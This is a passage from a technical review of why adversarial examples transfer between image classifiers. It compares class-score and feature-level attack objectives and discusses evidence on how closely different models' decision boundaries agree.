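Reliance on a decision boundary is thus a matter of degree, and the grade alone doesn't determine it. Within the class-score grade, reliance depends heavily on whether the objective compares classes. The Po+Trip loss in the table pulls the logits towards the target class and away from the original one.

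| Attack | What the objective uses | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, or HopSkipJump run on the source model | Position of the source model's boundary | Boundary-stopping |
| I-FGSM or PGD with cross-entropy, including masked PGD | Class probabilities | Class-score, with comparison |
| Po+Trip | Logits, with target class set against original class | Class-score, with comparison |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits (Weng and colleagues) | Softened class probabilities | Class-score, with comparison |
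| GAP and CDA generators | Forms of cross-entropy | Class-score, with comparison |
| TTP, source model trained on labels | All 1,000 class probabilities | Class-score, with comparison |
| Logit loss, or cosine similarity to $W_t$ | Score of the target class alone | Class-score, no comparison |
| Similarity to one class name in an image-text model | Score of the target class alone | Class-score, no comparison |
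| FDA+xent | Small classifiers plus the source model's cross-entropy | Class-score and labelled-feature |
| FDA below the logit layer | Small classifier on a hidden layer | Labelled-feature, with a new class boundary |
| Activation Attack | Hidden features of one target-class picture | Labelled-feature |
| Similarity to another picture in an image-text model | Features learned from captions | Between labelled-feature and label-free |
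| TTP with MoCo | Features learned without labels | Label-free |

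## The argument against relying on the source model's boundary

Naseer and colleagues blame poor transfer on variation in class boundaries. This variation hurts transfer only if following the source model's boundary draws the attack away from something that varies less. Treating transfer as a problem of learning from a sample helps show what else must be true for the argument to hold.

### Transfer as generalisation over models

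A network trained on too few pictures can learn accidents of those pictures, and then does well on them and badly on new ones. A transfer attack runs the same risk with the roles swapped, because the attacker fits a picture to a sample of models. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, write this down formally. Suppose the possible target models follow a probability distribution $P$. For an untargeted attack on a picture with correct label $y$, the attacker would like the altered picture $x'$ within the budget that has the highest expected loss:

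$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P}\big[J_f(x', y)\big]$$

Here $J_f$ is the cross-entropy on model $f$. The attacker can't compute this average, but can compute the one over the $N$ source models they hold:

$$L_E(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{f_i}(x', y)$$

The cat example used one source model, VGG19, so $N = 1$. A targeted attack minimises the loss for the target class instead, but is otherwise the same.

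Let $x^*$ be the best picture within the budget, the one that maximises $L_P$. Yao and colleagues call the shortfall $L_P(x^*) - L_P(x')$ the transferability error. We can split it into three parts:

$$[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)] + [L_E(x^*) - L_E(x')] + [L_E(x') - L_P(x')]$$

If the attacker has maximised $L_E$, the middle bracket can't be positive. Each of the others is at most the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ on any picture, so the error is at most twice that gap. With a single source model the gap can be huge, and the bound is then too loose to be of much use. If an attack stops too early, the middle bracket can be positive, and the attack then transfers badly because of poor optimisation, whatever the boundaries look like.

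*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* adds that source models need not come from the same population as targets. For example, the source may be a ResNet-50 and the target a vision transformer, which is built on attention instead of convolutions. Ten more ResNets would give a better estimate of the loss on ResNets in general, but might not help much in estimating the loss on transformers. The paper therefore splits the expected error on the target population into the error on the source population plus a "transferability gap", which is the difference between the two. This split holds for every attack by definition, so it explains nothing without an account of what makes the gap large.

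An attack overfits to the source model when its changes to the image raise $L_E$ but not $L_P$. In practice, claims of overfitting often rest on looser evidence. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, infer overfitting because attacks nearly always succeed more often on the source model than on other models. This is weak evidence, since any attack tuned on one model will tend to do best on that model.

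Their experiments contain better evidence. Their attack, ILAP, takes a perturbation from I-FGSM, records how it shifts the activations at one hidden layer, and looks for a new perturbation that shifts them further in the same direction. With a ResNet-18 source model trained on CIFAR-10, I-FGSM cut the source model's accuracy to 3.3% and ILAP cut it to 7.6%. On SENet18, I-FGSM cut accuracy to 44.4% and ILAP to 27.5%, and two other networks gave similar results. I-FGSM was therefore stronger on the source model but weaker on the other three, as we would expect if it overfits to the source. With DenseNet-121 as the source, however, ILAP was stronger on the source model too (1.7% accuracy left, against 2.6%), so I-FGSM had not found the strongest attack on the model it was optimising against.

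### Three premises

The argument against class scores needs three premises:

1. Class-score gradients favour whatever moves the source model's own boundary, whether or not other models respond to it.
2. Boundaries vary between models more than features do.
3. The perturbation budget is limited, so changes that work only on the source model crowd out changes that would work on many models.

If all three hold, an attack that follows class scores wastes part of its budget. Targeting internal features, or the general appearance of the target class, would work better.

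Naseer and colleagues come close to stating the first two premises when they write that iterative attacks follow class scores in directions that vary across models. They don't state the third, but the argument fails without it, because an attacker with no limit could make both the useful and the useless changes.

They also argue that class scores give generator attacks, which learn patterns from many images, only an impression of the target class that is "not fully representative of the target distribution". This objection concerns missing rather than misleading information. It could be true even if every model had the same boundaries, so evidence about boundaries can't settle it.

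The second premise is that boundaries vary more between models than hidden features do. Katzir and Elovici give a good reason for boundaries to vary. Training starts from random weights, and where training pictures are sparse, little corrects them, so the boundary's position there depends partly on chance. But the hidden features come from the same random start and the same training, so this explanation doesn't show that they vary any less.

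Researchers often assert that intermediate features contain more semantic information that different architectures share, as *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, does. They agree less about decision boundaries. Huang and colleagues say that the boundaries of different architectures often align, while Naseer and colleagues say that adversarial directions vary, and both cite the same 2016 paper by Yanpei Liu and colleagues. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) suggests that both claims can hold, because boundaries partly align close to natural images but can differ substantially further out, where the attack increasingly fits artefacts of the source model. If that is right, the premise that boundaries differ between architectures becomes more accurate as an attack proceeds.

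### A worked example

Suppose each model computes a single score, which is positive if the model sees a fire truck and negative if it sees a cat. Both models use a feature $s$. The source model also uses a feature $u$ that the target ignores, and the target uses a feature $v$ that the source ignores:

$$f_{\text{source}} = s + 2u, \qquad f_{\text{target}} = s + 2v$$

The clean picture has $s = -0.8$ and $u = v = 0$, so both scores start at −0.8. The attacker may change the three features by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.

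The gradient of the source score is $(1, 2, 0)$, with length $\sqrt{5}$. The attack therefore raises $s$ by $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ and $u$ by $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. The source score rises by 2.24, but the target score rises by only 0.45, the change in $s$.

| What the attacker moves | Change in $(s, u, v)$ | Source score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the source gradient | (0.45, 0.89, 0) | 1.44 | −0.35 |
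| $s$ alone | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $u$ alone | (0, 1, 0) | 1.2 | −0.8 |

In the first row, all three premises hold, and the attack fools the source model easily but not the target. Moving $s$ alone is a much weaker attack on the source model, but it transfers to the target. Huang and colleagues found this pattern with ResNet-18.

Moving $u$ alone is also a feature-level attack that does not use the source model's class score, yet it does worse on the target than the class-score attack did. Avoiding class scores therefore helps only if the target shares the chosen feature, and an attacker cannot tell from the source model alone that $s$ is the shared feature.

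The budget matters too. The gradient attack needs a budget of about 1.79 to fool the target, whereas moving $s$ alone needs 0.8. An experiment with a budget large enough for both attacks to succeed would not show this difference.

Katzir and Elovici mention that transfer rates change when the source and target models swap roles. This is hard to explain purely by disagreement between boundaries, which is the same in both directions. The example reproduces the finding if the target score is changed to $s + 0.5v$. An attack from the original source model still leaves that score at −0.35. In the other direction, the gradient puts most of its weight on $s$, which rises by 0.89, and the model with score $s + 2u$ ends at 0.09 and is fooled. Transfer here depends on how much weight the source model gives to its private feature, so the first premise can be nearly harmless for one source model and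 very harmful for another.

An attacker can also weaken the private features by averaging. Suppose they hold $N$ source models, each with a score of $s$ plus twice a private feature of its own. In the gradient of the average score, $s$ has weight 1 and each private feature has weight $2/N$, so the attack raises $s$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4/N}}$$

This is 0.45 for one model, 0.71 for four and 0.82 for eight, which is just enough to fool the target. The attack used only class scores and didn't require anyone to identify the shared feature. This fits the advice of Yao and colleagues to use more source models and more varied ones. If all eight were ResNets sharing a quirk that transformers lack, averaging would preserve it.

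### The same example with a per-pixel budget

Most transfer experiments cap the change to each pixel value and use the sign of the gradient, which can reverse the result. Suppose $s$, $u$ and $v$ are pixels that can each change by at most 1. The signs of the source gradient are $(1, 1, 0)$, so the attack raises both $s$ and $u$ by 1. The source score reaches 2.2 and the target score reaches 0.2.

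This attack transfers exactly as well as moving $s$ alone. The first two premises still hold, since the source model gives $u$ twice the weight of $s$ and the models differ on $u$ and $v$. But changing $u$ doesn't reduce how much $s$ can change, because each pixel has its own allowance, so the third premise is false here and the conclusion is too.

Real features depend on many pixels at once. Let $s = p_1 + p_2$ and $u = p_1 - p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are pixels, and let $v$ depend on some third pixel. The source score becomes

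$$s + 2u = 3p_1 - p_2$$

The sign attack now raises $p_1$ by 1 and lowers $p_2$ by 1. This adds 2 to $u$ and leaves $s$ unchanged, so the source score rises to 3.2 and the target score stays at −0.8. If the attacker had raised both pixels, both scores would have reached 1.2.

So the third premise holds again, and this time a larger budget doesn't help, because $s$ stays the same however far the two pixels move. Under a per-pixel cap, the argument depends on how often shared and private features require opposite changes to the same pixels, which we can't infer from the number of features that models share.

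### Why targeted attacks should suffer most

Write $z_k$ for the target model's logits, $y$ for the correct label and $t$ for the target class. Untargeted and targeted success then require:

$$\max_{k \neq y}\,(z_k - z_y) > 0 \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_{k \neq t}\,(z_t - z_k) > 0$$

With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the target model predicts any of the 999 wrong ones, while a targeted attack must finish on the correct side of all 999 boundaries between the chosen class and the others, in a model the attacker has never seen. If the target model's boundaries differ somewhat from the source model's, a push towards "fire truck" may end in "minivan", which counts only as an untargeted success.

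*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) compares its generator attack, M3D, with TTP. Both attacks changed the target models' predictions from the original label at similar rates, so an untargeted test would have shown little difference between them, but M3D reached the target class far more often.

If the argument is right, replacing class scores with shared features should help targeted attacks more than untargeted ones on the same models and images. Low targeted success rates alone are not evidence for the argument, because targeted attacks are harder whether or not it is right.

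### What would count for or against each premise

A trade-off like the one with ResNet-18 is evidence for the first premise, particularly if it persists after both attacks have converged. A class-score attack that transfers as well as a feature-level or distribution-matching attack from the same source model would be evidence against the premise.

M3D is close to such a case. It starts from a bound under which the targeted error on an unseen model is at most the error on a source model, plus the largest disagreement between any two competent models on the altered pictures, plus a minor term. The method trains a generator with ordinary cross-entropy on two source models. It also keeps retraining those models to disagree about the altered pictures while still classifying clean ones correctly, and trains the generator to make them agree. In attacks transferred from VGG19 to ResNet-152, M3D reached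 the target class 68.41% of the time, compared with 27.18% for TTP. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* ranks M3D highest on average among the generator attacks it tested.

The comparison is not quite fair, since M3D has two source models and keeps changing them. In a more informative test from the same paper, Zhao, Chu and colleagues trained their generator against one fixed ResNet-50, which leaves only the cross-entropy objective. The table gives this generator's targeted success rates (%) beside those Naseer and colleagues report for TTP and for GAP, the older cross-entropy generator.

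| Target model | Cross-entropy, one fixed source | TTP | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 71.26 | 78.15 | 58.47 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.73 | 81.64 | 71.72 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.36 | 80.56 | 64.89 |

Plain cross-entropy is about level with TTP on two of the three targets. The older generator did much worse with the same kind of objective, so a good part of TTP's lead over it may come from training details. I don't think this refutes the first premise, since class-score gradients may still contain a lot that is specific to the source model. It does count against the strong version of that premise, which holds that any attack following these gradients must transfer poorly.

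Testing the second premise requires measuring how well boundaries and features each agree across the same pairs of models. The premise would gain support if features agreed clearly better than boundaries, and lose it if both agreed about equally well. The measurements should cover altered images as well as clean ones, because agreement may fall with distance from natural images. Correlations with transfer are a less direct test. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that the source model's smoothness and its similarity to the target both correlate strongly with attack success. This helps an attacker choose a source model, but it doesn't show that they should avoid its class scores.

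A natural test of the third premise is to remove part of the perturbation's guidance and see whether transfer improves. Wang, Mo and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024). Each block of the network adds a correction $f(z)$ to its input $z$, and the path that carries $z$ forward unchanged is called a skip connection. In one dimension, backpropagation through a block multiplies the gradient by $1 + f'(z)$. They dropped the $f'(z)$ term in the last two blocks, and the success rate on VGG19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%.

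The gain on VGG19 suggests that the dropped part was displacing something more useful or actively harming the attack, which supports the third premise. Removing a part that was useless but harmless should have made no difference. But the network's outputs, its boundaries and the class-score loss were all unchanged. The attacker got better transfer from the same class score by changing how its gradient was propagated back to the pixels.

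All these tests need to use the same images for every attack. Katzir and Elovici made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images and tested them on 100 networks. The standard deviation of the untargeted transfer rate was 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 across all examples. The choice of image mattered far more than the choice among those perturbations, so two attacks tested on different images could easily differ for reasons unrelated to their objectives.

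## How closely the boundaries of different models agree

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) supports both of the seemingly opposite claims about boundaries that Huang and colleagues and Naseer and colleagues drew from it. As a picture of a cat is altered, two models can stop classifying it as a cat at almost the same distance from the original but then give it different labels. An untargeted attack requires the models to agree only on where the cat label ends, while a targeted attack also requires them to agree on the new label.

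### Five ImageNet models in one plane

Liu and colleagues used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with 100 ImageNet images that all five models classified correctly. They attacked each model for 100 steps, by which point the loss had levelled off, and tested the results on the other four. For targeted attacks, they chose by hand target classes far in meaning from the correct ones. The root-mean-square change was about 23 levels, more than a budget of ε = 16 allows. They then attacked four models together, averaging their class probabilities, and tested the results on the fifth.

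The table gives success rates (%) on each target model. The ranges cover the four possible single sources.

| Target model | Untargeted, one source | Untargeted, four sources | Targeted, one source | Targeted, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81 | 100 | 1–4 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87 | 99 | 1–2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83 | 98 | 0–3 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 79–81 | 94 | 1–2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95 | 95 | 1 | 11 |

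GoogLeNet was the easiest model to fool from a single source and the hardest to make predict a chosen class. The four-source targeted attack also used larger perturbations, of about 30 levels, but Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they enlarged the single-source perturbations, so the extra source models probably account for most of the gain. All these attacks used class scores, so class scores alone cannot explain why single-source targeted attacks fail.

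One experiment mapped the labels that five models gave to variations of a picture $x$ of an anemone fish. The picture was varied along two perpendicular directions, the gradient of VGG-16 ($\delta_1$) and a random direction ($\delta_2$), so each point $(u,v)$ in the plane stands for the picture $x + u\delta_1 + v\delta_2$. The region labelled "anemone fish" had a similar outline in all five models. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets. Further out, the labels differed, even among the ResNets.

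VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its "anemone fish" region that the other models lacked. An attack that ends in this hole fools only VGG-16, which is a clear example of overfitting to the source model.

Across the whole plane, each model predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so a targeted attack confined to this plane would fail for the other 98% of classes, even on the source model. For a second plane, Liu and colleagues used the direction of a successful targeted attack built from four source models, not including ResNet-101. The four source models' regions for the target class overlapped closely. ResNet-101's region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller.

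These planes come from a single picture and show two dimensions out of about 150,000, so they illustrate agreement without measuring it.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different models are almost perpendicular. This may be compatible with aligned boundaries, because almost perpendicular gradients can still agree far better than chance. Suppose the target's boundary is flat and lies at distance $R$ from the picture. An attack whose direction has a cosine of $c$ with the shortest route reaches the boundary after a distance of $R/c$. At a cosine of 0.1, which is almost perpendicular, the attack has to travel ten times as far. Two random directions in 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, which would make the distance nearly 400 times as long. An attack that follows an almost perpendicular gradient may therefore still reach the target's boundary if its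 budget is many times $R$.

### Measuring the gap between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, replaced the pictures with distances. Write $f(x)$ for the label a model gives to $x$, and let $d$ be a direction of length one. The distance to the model's boundary in that direction is

$$D_d(f, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x + \epsilon d) \neq f(x)\}$$

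and the gap between the boundaries of two models is

$$G_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \big|D_d(f_1, x) - D_d(f_2, x)\big|$$

They measured both in three directions. The legitimate direction points to the nearest test example of another class, the adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made on $f_1$, and the random direction points to a random input that $f_1$ puts in another class. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on either MNIST digits or DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless.

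For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance to either boundary in all three directions. In the direction from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the digit, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary. However, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the support vector machine was the source model, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how their implementation handles multiple classes.

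For a pair of neural networks, the average distance from an input to the source model's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. On average, an attack that goes about 20% further than it needs to on the source model would therefore also cross the target's boundary. The attacks tested went much further, to a distance of 5. Adversarially training the target widened the gap to 0.63, still far too small to stop an attack of that size. However, this was an early form of adversarial training, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained resisted transfer much better.

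Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many perpendicular directions lead to an adversarial example from the same digit. If $k$ perpendicular directions all have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, then

$$k \leq \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

so an attacker who accepts weaker alignment has more directions to choose from. With two fully connected networks, they found 44.28 successful directions on the source model on average, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. By the formula, 44 equally aligned directions have cosines of at most 0.15. On digits, at least, a perturbation can be nearly perpendicular to a model's gradient and still fool it.

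Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks of different designs, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred on average, though random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions therefore comes from one pair of simple networks and a large perturbation limit. A change of length 5, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, moves each pixel by about 18% of its range.

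### Shared and private perturbations near the same picture

Part of the agreement comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues trained models to tell threes from sevens, then shifted each test digit along the difference between the average three and the average seven. Computing this shift requires no source model, yet it reduced accuracy from at least 98% to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional network.

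They also built a case in which adversarial examples do not transfer between accurate models. On the ordinary threes and sevens, adversarial examples transferred between the linear and the quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. Neither pixel helps identify the digit by itself, so the linear model does not use the pair. The quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly.

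Both models remained easy to fool. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model and changing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one, but neither change transferred to the other model. This is an actual example of the private feature $u$ described earlier, although Tramèr and colleagues had to add it to the data, and they leave open whether any natural dataset contains something similar.

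A theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a lower bound on how often some perturbation fools two classifiers at once, but it doesn't show that an attack on one of them will find that perturbation. The theorem concerns pictures that a generator produces from random numbers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of these pictures, the guaranteed share of pictures with a perturbation that fools both is only $2\delta$ lower than the guarantee for a single classifier. This doesn't rule out the two-pixel case, where making both changes at once fools both models, but an attack on either model alone doesn't find that combination.

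Perturbations that fool one model but not another are just as easy to find as perturbations that fool both, if someone searches for them. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched for them using the weights of two ImageNet models, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Ordinary adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 50.28% of the time. The new search cut this rate to 0.58%, while the rate on ResNet-50 stayed at 99.63%.

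So almost every image has nearby perturbations on which two models disagree, however closely their boundaries match in a plot. The first premise of the argument therefore matters more than the second. Some nearby perturbations fool both models and others fool only one, so transfer depends on which kind a class-score gradient tends to find.

### Two puzzles about similarity

Two findings are hard to explain if transfer comes from similar boundaries. One is the asymmetry between source and target models already mentioned. The other, noted by Katzir and Elovici, is that targeted and untargeted attacks transfer at different rates, although models with similar boundaries should give the same labels. These findings led some researchers to other explanations, such as architecture or the smoothness of gradients.

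Katzir and Elovici prove that the target's decision boundaries alone determine whether it misclassifies a particular altered image, so architecture and smoothness matter only because they shape those boundaries. This is correct but doesn't explain the asymmetry.

Attacks can transfer from one model to another but not back, even though the gap between the two boundaries is the same in both directions. Suppose that, along some line, model A's boundary is 2 units from the picture and model B's is 3. A smallest-change attack on A stops just past 2 units and does not fool B, while the same attack on B stops just past 3 and fools A as well. A fixed limit on the size of the change can give the same result. If both attacks move 2.5 units along this line, they end at the same picture, which fools A but not B. In practice, each attack follows its own source model's gradient, so the two attacks also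 move in different directions and test the boundaries in different places.

Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than in the other. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, attacks from ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while attacks from GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 61% of the time. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models, found that VGG models were the best sources for every attack used. But in Wang and colleagues' ordinary attacks, VGG-16 was the worst of three sources, fooling ResNet-50 only 37.93% of the time. How well an architecture works as a source therefore seems to depend on the attack and on the other models in the comparison.

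Katzir and Elovici's own experiments appear to show that boundaries differ widely between models. Their source model and 100 target models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. On MNIST, adversarial examples fooled a target 8% of the time, and the target gave the same wrong label as the source 2% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 36% and 23%.

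These rates are low partly because HopSkipJump leaves each picture very close to the source model's boundary. The picture then transfers only if the target's boundary is at least as near in the direction of the perturbation. The attack also picks a direction in which the source's boundary is unusually near, and other models' boundaries will usually be further away in that direction. The smallest-change perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues transferred far better once enlarged, probably for the same reason. A gap between boundaries as small as the one Tramèr and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with an 8% transfer rate.

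The same MNIST examples fooled random forests, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, 74% of the time, even though forests resemble the source network far less than the 100 other networks do. The forests may simply be fragile, in which case a transfer rate partly measures how close the target's boundaries are to ordinary pictures.

Katzir and Elovici also made matching sets of examples on two source models that differed only in their starting weights. The two sources agreed on whether an example would transfer in about 80% of cases, but largely because most examples failed from both. Agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer when examples that fooled no target from either source were excluded. They conclude that an attacker who cannot tolerate a single failure should not rely on transfer. This is reasonable for examples on the boundary but less convincing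 for attacks that go well past it, since the untargeted four-source attacks of Liu and colleagues fooled the remaining model at least 94% of the time.

### Which class lies beyond the boundary

The way researchers measured the boundaries explains the second puzzle. The distance $D_d$ ends where the model's label stops being correct, whichever label replaces it. The closely matching outlines in the anemone-fish plane also separate the correct label from all others. Suppose the source model stops predicting "cat" at a distance of 1.6 and the target at 1.9. Both methods would show the two boundaries as close, even if the source predicts "fire truck" beyond its boundary and the target predicts "minivan" beyond its own. An image past both boundaries would then be only an untargeted success.

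Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, took adversarial examples that had fooled the source model and sorted the target model's predictions into three groups: the correct label, the source's wrong label ("same mistake") and some other wrong label ("different mistake"). They used three datasets with ten classes each. For every pair of models, they also used Tramèr and colleagues' measure to compute the gap between the decision boundaries in the direction of an untargeted attack.

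When the target erred, it usually made the same mistake as the source. Pairs with smaller gaps also made the same mistakes more often, and the correlation between gap size and shared mistakes was stronger than −0.90 in every case plotted.

But different mistakes never disappeared. They made up around 20% of cases in one-step targeted attacks on STL-10, a set of small photographs, even when the two models had the same architecture and starting weights. They occurred even between a model and an earlier version of itself from the same training run. With larger perturbations, the two models made the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes stayed level or rose. Waseda and colleagues think different mistakes occur because models give different weights to the same faint patterns in a picture.

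Their results seem much more favourable to targeted attacks than the 0–4% of Liu and colleagues. The number of classes must explain some of the difference, because a target model that picks at random among nine wrong labels will match the source 11% of the time. The choice of wrong class probably matters too. An untargeted attack tends to end in the nearest class, which may well be the same for both models, as "orange" was for the three ResNets. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose distant classes, so their attacks had to get past many nearer ones.

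Targeted transfer is harder because the attack has to end in the target class's region, which most directions from the picture do not reach and which can be much smaller in the target model than in the source. Liu and colleagues' second plane suggests that different models' regions for this class often overlap near their centres, so an attack that only just enters the source model's region can easily miss the overlap. Training the attack on four models pushes it towards points that all four assign to the target class, and these points are more likely to lie in a fifth model's region too.

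The evidence for the second premise is mixed. For untargeted attacks on models trained on the same data, the evidence is mostly against the claim that boundaries vary a lot. For targeted attacks, which Naseer and colleagues set out to improve, models disagree considerably about which class lies beyond the boundary. None of these studies shows that features vary less than boundaries.

### Measurements on newer models

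Most of these distances come from digits, malware or small photographs, and the ImageNet plots come from one picture and five models from 2014 and 2015. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, plotted boundaries for a wider range of architectures. Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries, while repeated training runs of one architecture gave very similar ones. That similarity is compatible with the low transfer rates of Katzir and Elovici, since two boundaries can look alike in a plot and still be far enough apart to determine whether a picture on one of them fools the other model.

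Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they searched for the shortest change that alters the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions between these. The boundary stayed close throughout, and its distance grew slowly as they added directions. Tramèr and colleagues had found that adversarial directions are plentiful, and these measurements extend that finding to larger networks.

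The training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than the architecture did. Adversarial training moved boundaries away from the images and flattened them. The small displacement that Tramèr and colleagues saw in 2017 is therefore a poor guide to networks with stronger adversarial training.

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong classes lay near each picture. For pictures from eight of the ten classes, the mix was less even in an ordinarily trained network than in an adversarially trained one. If a few wrong classes dominate around each picture, and they are the same few in different models, that would help explain why different models so often make the same mistake. But the measurements describe each network separately, so they cannot show whether the same classes dominate in two networks.

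*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares networks by their layer activations rather than their decision boundaries. The convolutional networks it studied had an average similarity of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while transfer success varied widely between networks and attacks. Overall similarity varied too little from pair to pair to account for much of this variation.

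The most useful missing measurement for a current pair of models, such as a convolutional network and a vision transformer, is how much their regions for the same target class overlap around ordinary ImageNet pictures. The gap $G_d$ does not measure this overlap because it does not depend on the new label. Measuring it would require repeating Liu and colleagues' analysis of their second plane over many pictures, target classes and directions.

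## Objectives that act on internal features

If hidden features vary less between models than class boundaries do, an attack aimed at features should transfer better than one aimed at class scores. Many published comparisons seem to show this, but several attacks that researchers call feature-level use the source model's class score to set their direction. Their success is therefore weak evidence that avoiding class scores helps.

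In the formulas below, $F_l(x)$ denotes the source model's activations at layer $l$ for image $x$. The altered image $x'$ must stay within the perturbation budget ε.

### Pushing activations away from the clean picture

The simplest feature-level objective uses no label. Three years before TTP, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, proposed moving the activations as far as possible from those of the clean picture:

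$$\max_{x'} \; \|F_l(x') - F_l(x)\|_2$$

The attack begins by adding random noise to $x$, because when $x'$ equals $x$ the distance is zero and its gradient gives no useful direction. Naseer and colleagues used VGG-16 as the source model and took $F_l$ from the third of its five convolutional blocks. Because the objective doesn't use classes, they could also try it on an object detector and on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

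The idea came from observing I-FGSM attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. With more steps, the attack shifted the hidden activations less, and its images fooled the related Inception-v4 less often. MI-FGSM, a variant that adds a running sum of earlier gradients to each step, still shifted the activations by a large amount.

The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues (2019), which Gu and colleagues put in the same category, is more selective. It splits each layer's activations into those above average on the clean picture, $F_l^{+}$, and those below, $F_l^{-}$. It then weakens the strong ones, which presumably support the current label, and strengthens the weak ones:

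$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_l \Big[\log\|F_l^{-}(x')\|_2 - \log\|F_l^{+}(x')\|_2\Big]$$

This still requires no label, although it makes a guess about which activations the label depends on.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested plain disruption as an untargeted attack while developing their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), transferring from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 to VGG19. They also tested a combined attack that disrupts the activations and lowers a small classifier's confidence in the correct class. At ε = 8, VGG19 misclassified 79% of the combined attack's images on average, 27 points more than for the best class-score attack. At ε = 4, the rate was 37%, a lead of 9 points. With DenseNet-121 as the source, disruption alone did slightly better than the combination. An attack that uses no class information can therefore beat class-score attacks at untargeted transfer, at least when every attack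 has only ten steps.

Disruption can't carry out a targeted attack, because it makes the activations different without making them resemble anything in particular.

### Extending a direction that already works

Huang and colleagues' ILAP looks for the picture $x''$ that shifts layer $l$ furthest in the direction already set by an existing adversarial example $x'$, its guide:

$$\max_{x''} \; \big(F_l(x'') - F_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(F_l(x') - F_l(x)\big)$$

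Suppose the guide shifted two activations by (3, 1). Repeating that shift gives a dot product of 10, while a shift of (6, 1) gives 19, so the second scores higher under ILAP even though its direction is slightly different. Huang and colleagues reason that a longer shift transfers better, and that the pixel budget limits the change to the picture but not the change it causes inside the network. A variant called ILAF scores length and direction separately. It lowered the target models' accuracy by about one percentage point more than ILAP did, but needed tuning for each model.

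The gain from ILAP depends on the attack that supplies the guide. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, from ResNet-18 to SENet18 with a budget of about 4 levels, ILAP lowered the target's accuracy by 17 points more than I-FGSM did. MI-FGSM alone left SENet18 with 33.8% accuracy, and ILAP with an MI-FGSM guide left it with 30.6%. Adding momentum to the class-score attack therefore accounts for about 11 of those 17 points without using hidden features.

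DeepFool, which stops just past the source model's boundary, left SENet18 with 87.4% accuracy. ILAP cut this to 43.7% using DeepFool's adversarial images as guides. Much of that gain probably comes from using the whole pixel budget, which DeepFool doesn't do. The attack was still weaker than with an I-FGSM guide, so the perturbation's direction matters as well as its size.

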